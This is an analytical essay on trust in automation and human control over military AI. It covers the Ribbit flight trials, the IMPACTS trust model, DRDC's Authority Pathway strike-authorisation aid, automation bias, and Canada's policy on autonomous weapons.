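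Trust grew slowly in cruise, where the software always gave a smoother ride and held its path more precisely than the test pilot. The exception was in tests that deliberately rocked the aircraft to measure its stability. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they flew the aircraft themselves, although they knew the software had finer control. The threshold was highest during landing, then returned to its taxiing level once the aircraft left the runway.

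The pattern is believable, but it is weak evidence for the model. Wang and colleagues state that the flights were not designed to study trust and that participants reconstructed their ratings afterwards, based partly on when the pilot had disengaged the software and on the pilot's body language. If participants inferred low trust from a takeover, their ratings can't show that low trust caused it. The published curves come from sample sequences in normal operation, so they provide little evidence about how trust falls after a serious failure and none about whether trust repair works.

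Wang and colleagues also have a stake in the result. Five of the seven work for Ribbit, which developed the software and treats some of its details as proprietary. The other two, Hou and Dunwoody, helped write the IMPACTS paper. Wang and colleagues themselves conclude that their approach cannot yet produce detailed numerical predictions of trust, and they call for controlled tests with repeatable manoeuvres.

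Taxiing shows another problem with the threshold. A test pilot sometimes took over because the software accelerated and braked more gently than a human pilot would, and the test wasn't about taxiing. Wang and colleagues describe this as impatience raising the trust threshold. A simpler explanation is that the pilot trusted the software to taxi safely but wanted to get on with the job, much like Lee and See's driver who leaves the navigation app off for a short trip. If the threshold can rise for any reason that leads someone to take over, the model can account for any takeover after it happens but can't predict when one will occur.

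### Two different thresholds

The pilot's threshold is a minimum amount of trust that depends on what is at stake, while the thresholds in Hou's trust management system limit how far trust may differ from trustworthiness. A person with perfectly calibrated trust can still be right to take control if that trust is below the minimum.

Suppose the software warrants a trust level of 0.7 during a gusty landing and the pilot's trust is also 0.7, so the management system detects no mismatch. A pilot who requires 0.8 to let the software land in such wind will still take over, and no apology or explanation is needed. On the taxiway, the software might warrant 0.9 while a cautious pilot's trust is 0.6. If the pilot requires only 0.2 there, the pilot will leave the software in charge, but the mismatch of 0.3 could still trigger a trust repair that the task does not need.

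A designer who confused the two thresholds might treat every takeover on landing as a failure of trust and discourage pilots from taking over, which would weaken a useful safeguard. The pilot's own threshold can also be badly set, for instance if it falls after many uneventful flights while the danger stays the same. Better calibrated trust in the software would not correct this, because the pilot would be misjudging the danger rather than the software.

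### Measuring trust while it changes

A trust management system has to detect changes in trust as they happen, and recent evidence suggests this will be difficult. In *Measuring Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Wettstein, Wambsganss and colleagues (2025) had 228 people make stock-market investments with a simulated AI system. They compared a single question, a full questionnaire, and a trust game, in which people's choices reveal their trust. Only the questionnaire detected changes in trust, though the game was useful for following changes in reliance.

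*Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* found no such advantage for questionnaires in a COVID-19 triage scenario, where a single question was as sensitive to changes in trust as two established questionnaires. The studies used different tasks, and perhaps any reasonable scale can register a large enough error. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) starts from another concern, that surveys written for human teams or ordinary automation may miss what is distinctive about teams of people and autonomous systems.

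Questionnaires also take time. Ranes and colleagues gave their aviators a 12-item questionnaire after each trial. A pilot cannot fill one in during a landing, when trust and the need for it may be changing fastest. A single question might be practical between tasks, but the evidence is conflicting on whether it would detect a change in trust.

The alternatives that don't interrupt people measure something other than trust. Behaviour shows reliance, while physiological signals such as heart rate show arousal. Ranes and colleagues left physiological signals out of their trust measures because arousal is a better sign of stress. A pilot's heart rate may rise during landing because landing is dangerous, regardless of what the pilot thinks of the software. If a trust management system treated this as distrust, it might display an unnecessary apology just before touchdown.

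Hou recognizes that the system can work only as well as the trust measures available in the field, and plans to test them in simulations and field trials. Some useful interventions would not require measuring trust. For example, if a robot has lost GPS and its operator has not checked its position since, the system can warn the operator about the lost signal.

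## Human judgement and authority over the use of weapons

An operator can have the right amount of trust in a weapon system and still have no say in what it attacks. Suppose a ship's defences select and fire at incoming missiles within two seconds, and are right 99% of the time. A supervisor who believes they are right 99% of the time has perfectly calibrated trust but does not choose the targets.

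Meaningful human control is the requirement that people make informed and effective decisions about the use of force and are accountable for them. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase, which has strongly influenced UN talks on autonomous weapons. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes that the concept still has theoretical, practical and legal ambiguities.

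McFarland (2022), in *Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks*, offers a more definite legal standard, under which the people responsible for an attack need enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and the surroundings, and enough ability to change what the weapon does as circumstances change. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) would vary the required control with the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its tasks. Under such rules, defending a ship on the open sea might need less supervision than a strike in a town.

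Two accidents that Puscas describes show how control can fail. In 2003 a US Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Its operators had too little training, their displays were confusing and sometimes incorrect, and they had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Even an operator who rightly distrusted the system could have done little in that time. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* had full authority to hold fire, but a badly designed display made an Iranian airliner appear to be descending towards the ship, and they shot it down. Overtrust contributed, since nobody challenged the system's identification, but the crew also lacked the information to use their authority well.

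### The Authority Pathway

The centre's most direct attempt to support human authority grew out of mistakes made in a simulated mission in January 2015. Ten Canadian military personnel, divided into two drone crews, had to find an insurgent leader, watch over a convoy and support air strikes in a coastal city. One crew struck a target without considering the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when force is allowed) or the law of armed conflict. It did not check for likely harm to civilians beforehand or assess the damage afterwards.

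Feedback from the crews led to the idea of a shared screen showing which permissions they needed and which they already had. This became the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement. The display addressed only part of the problem, because the expert who observed the mission also found gaps in doctrine, leadership and coordination, and recommended more training.

Hou and colleagues describe a ten-step process that begins once the crew has found and located a possible target. In outline, it runs as follows:

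1. The crew completes a checklist confirming the target's identity.
2. The crew commander asks the tasking authority, who is outside the crew, for permission to use force.
3. The crew plans the strike while estimating the harm it could do to civilians and their property.
4. The commander reports that the crew is ready and asks for permission to release the weapon.
5. The crew marks the target with a laser if necessary, and fires.

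Someone must keep the target in view throughout the process, which can take hours. The tasking authority can read the completed checklists before answering either request. If an item is missing or inadequate, the authority can flag it and send the request back with instructions.

A shared status display, which Hou and colleagues call a "state board", shows the crew and the tasking authority which steps are complete, what comes next and why a step has stalled. Users can click on an item for more detail. The steps vary with the mission because a crew helping troops under fire cannot follow the same procedure as one that has watched a suspect all afternoon.

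When someone orders the launch of a lethal weapon, the software aid gathers information about the target area and the available weapons, then checks the planned strike against pre-programmed rules of engagement, law and procedures. If the estimated civilian harm is too high or the strike would break the rules, the aid blocks the launch and offers the tasking authority an alternative, such as a non-lethal response.

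In 2017 the designers planned for the software to show nearby civilians and friendly forces on a map and leave the operator to judge whether the area was clear. By the 2018 exercise, the software was estimating civilian harm automatically. People cope worse with failures when automation takes on more of the task, so this change may weaken the judgement that the software is meant to support.

### What the Australian exercise tested

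The main evaluation took place in November 2018 at Autonomous Warrior, the allied exercise in Australia. Engineers built the aid into a system for controlling several uncrewed vehicles at once. The system, called IMPACT and later AIM, is unrelated to the IMPACTS trust model.

Seven military experts took part. In the live trials they watched an experienced operator direct real and simulated vehicles through three scenarios. In the simulated trials they took turns as the operator, protecting a site against intruders and attackers. After their turn as operator and again at the end, each expert rated the whole system's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 on seven dimensions: reliability, dependability, predictability, availability, resilience, safety and security.

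Hou and colleagues do not report the scores, but they do report that four of the seven experts named the Authority Pathway among the system's top three strengths. One liked that "it doesn't let you inadvertently engage before you have permission", and another called it the most trustworthy part of the system. These comments are good evidence that the aid was usable and that these experts valued it. But even if the seven had been a random sample of military experts, the result would be compatible with anywhere from about 18% to 90% of all such experts ranking it that highly.

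The exercise could not show how much the aid improved decisions. It combined prototypes from several countries, and Hou and colleagues state that the evaluators could not assess the technologies separately. They conclude that the aid reduces errors and shortens engagements, but give no figures for either and no comparison with crews working without it.

The exercise provides even less evidence about IMPACTS. The rating scale covered security and several aspects of performance, but had no dimension for intention, measurability, communication or transparency. Some comments concerned transparency, including praise for the "great visibility of engagement status". In their 2021 paper, Hou and colleagues acknowledged that the exercise "only indirectly assessed" the model's validity and called for direct tests. Yet in 2024 Hou wrote that the concept and its trust requirements "have been validated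 in a large-scale military exercise". Hou cited the 2021 paper and a 2022 article, and described no further trial.

The 2021 wording is the accurate one. A shared checklist and a lock on the weapon could help a crew regardless of the designers' theory of trust. The first design of the aid also appeared in 2016, four years before Hou's paper on the original six properties, although the ideas may have circulated earlier. A direct test would compare versions of the aid that differ in one property. For example, half of the crews could use a state board that explains why a step has stalled, while the other half use one that shows only that the step has stalled.

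### Where the checks could fail

If 5 of every 100 requests identified the wrong person, a tasking authority who approved every completed checklist would approve those 5 along with the 95 sound requests. Their sensitivity, by the measure used in the identification experiments, would be zero, because they would be as likely to approve a bad request as a good one. Yet their record would look respectable, because 95% of their approvals would be correct.

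In Anglican Journal's *Project Ploughshares researcher calls for 'meaningful human control' over AI-enabled warfare*, a researcher at the Canadian peace research group describes cases of people "rubber-stamping" actions that an AI system recommended. A tidy, completed checklist could encourage this. Puscas reports that people cannot stay vigilant for long while passively supervising automation, and that the more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely they are to notice critical information.

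Asking for permission twice helps less than two independent reviews would. If the tasking authority misses one flaw in five, two independent reviews would miss only one in 25. But the request to release the weapon follows the strike plan and the harm estimate, so the tasking authority may not recheck a mistaken identification they accepted in the earlier request. Trainers could measure how carefully a tasking authority reads requests by inserting some with known flaws and counting how many the authority sends back. The prototype can already record and replay a session for later review.

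A conscientious tasking authority can still approve a strike that would harm civilians if the civilian-harm estimate is wrong. Suppose a family enters a house before the drone arrives, but the software estimates that no civilians are inside. The planned strike passes the programmed rules, and the state board marks the step complete. The crew commander and the tasking authority then approve the strike, relying on the same false estimate that the rules check used.

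The board would show everyone that the estimate was finished, but they needed to know what it was based on. Showing how long the drone had watched the house and which entrances it could not see would be more useful than a bare percentage. Puscas asks what an operator should do on learning that a target is 87% likely to be legitimate, and what the other 13% means.

The experts in Australia said the aid's estimates had "prevented casualties", but Hou and colleagues report no trial with a deliberately wrong estimate. Their account of the automatic estimate covers the vehicles' capabilities and whether the planned effect was lethal, but does not explain how the software would detect civilians. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, Chateigner (2026) proposes that auditors use undisclosed test cases to try to make military AI fail. This would suit the harm estimate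 well, since its developers could not tune it to the test. Chateigner concluded from eight cases between 1988 and 2025 that no single safeguard is enough, and so also proposes named people to hold accountable and tiered thresholds for deployment.

The software can also wrongly block a strike. Suppose a crew is watching a suspect when a friendly patrol nearby comes under fire. The software should switch to the rules for supporting troops in contact, either automatically or when the crew manually selects them. If it keeps the old rules, it could block a lawful strike that would save the patrol.

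Hou and colleagues say that the tasking authority can then "alter or stop the launch", but do not say whether they can order the original strike anyway. If they cannot, the software can block some strikes that the tasking authority wants to carry out. Many people would accept that because it favours restraint, but if members of the patrol die, it is unclear who should answer for it, since the tasking authority wanted to act and the programmers may have written the rule months earlier.

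Allowing an override creates the opposite risk. After several mistaken refusals, a tasking authority might start overriding every refusal, including the one that would have protected a family. One compromise would be to let the tasking authority override a refusal only after identifying the faulty rule or information and recording the reason. A person would still make the decision, but these steps take time, so tasking authorities would have to practise doing them quickly.

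### How much the crew needs to understand

Hou and colleagues argue that, because operations move quickly, operators can do without knowing the "detailed inner workings of the black box". Yet transparency is one of their seven properties, and the 2024 paper requires an AI system's "decision reasoning" to be explainable to its human partner.

These positions are compatible if "inner workings" means computer code, because a commander does not need to know how an image classifier weighs each pixel. But Hou and colleagues define the black box here as "the target engagement process", which the crew and the tasking authority must answer for.

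Their argument also fits poorly with the research they cite. They take their advice to explain a system's protection rather than its workings from Wolter Pieters, who meant it for information security. By their own summary, explaining the inner workings is better for AI decisions. The civilian-harm estimate is an AI decision about whom a strike may kill, but they apply the security advice to it.

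UN discussions have set a higher standard. In a 2021 summary, which Puscas reprints, the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons called for operators and commanders to have "a sufficient understanding" of their machines and the algorithms that control them. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* adds that users must understand the environment in which they use the weapon.

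Puscas warns, however, that explanations can overwhelm people, add to their workload in combat, or persuade them to accept a result they should have checked. A crew could learn in training what the harm estimate cannot detect, such as people inside a building. During the mission, they would then need to see only what information the current estimate uses, how old that information is and what is missing.

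### Influence on policy

The clearest documented influence of this work is on the UNIDIR report. Puscas interviewed Hou in April 2022, thanks Hou for advice, and cites Hou's work on interface design and on monitoring an operator's mental state. In one example from the interview, an operator enters a target's coordinates and the system responds with its own assessment, including likely collateral damage. This resembles the Authority Pathway, but Puscas mentions neither the Authority Pathway nor IMPACTS by name, so the report is evidence of Hou's influence as an expert on interfaces rather than of the trust model's influence.

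Under the IMPACTS model, machines should show integrity and leadership, which invites confusion about legal responsibility. In 2019 the UN expert group agreed that policy measures should not treat autonomous weapons as if they were human. Puscas accepts "teaming" as a technical metaphor but warns that it must not confuse questions of legal responsibility.

According to the biography in Hou's 2024 paper, Hou's job includes giving policy recommendations on AI to senior defence officials and partner organizations, including the UN. The biography does not show which recommendations anyone followed, and there is little evidence of their effect within Canada. Advice from the defence department's own research agency may have helped to shape the department's AI strategy, but Hou's job description does not establish that.

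*Canada's Views on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a 2025 Government of Canada submission to the UN, stresses "the centrality of maintaining human control and oversight". It also calls for future UN resolutions to address automation bias and operators' over-reliance on AI. The centre has studied this misuse problem for years, but researchers in many countries study it too, and the submission does not mention DRDC.

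Canada's commitment to human control is also vague. Its defence policy, *Strong, Secure, Engaged*, promised "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force, and the government's *Canada Commentary on the Guiding Principles* (2022) repeats the phrase for autonomous weapons. The commentary places accountability in a responsible chain of command, from software design to mission authorization. In *How Canada can get up to speed*, Project Ploughshares asks the government to clarify what "appropriate" means. Without a definition, even a tasking authority who approves every request could count as appropriately involved.

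Martin (2026), in *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, describes Canada's approach to a treaty as "studied ambiguity". Canada has expressed support for a ban on fully autonomous weapons but has avoided backing negotiations on binding rules. The main proposal is a "rolling text" from the UN expert group. In September 2025, 42 states supported using it as the basis for negotiations, and by March 2026 more than 70 did. Martin argues that Canada should join them because the text closely matches Canada's stated views on human control.

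The expert group's mandate was due to expire at a review conference in November 2026, where Stop Killer Robots (2026) wanted states to agree to negotiate a protocol. Volpi Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, urges middle powers to keep pressing for responsible use as the major military powers lose interest. The Centre for International Policy Studies (CIPS) in Ottawa added two articles to the Canadian debate, *Ensuring the Role of Humans in Military Applications of AI* (2026) in October and *Governing Military AI* (2026) in November.

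Canada could make its commitment more precise without waiting for a treaty. Its armed forces already review whether new weapons comply with the laws of war, and Policy Options (2025) argues that, before the military buys a system, these reviews should define and quantify the human control it requires. For an aid like the Authority Pathway, a review could set a minimum time for the tasking authority to consider a request and a minimum share of deliberately flawed requests that the authority must catch in training.
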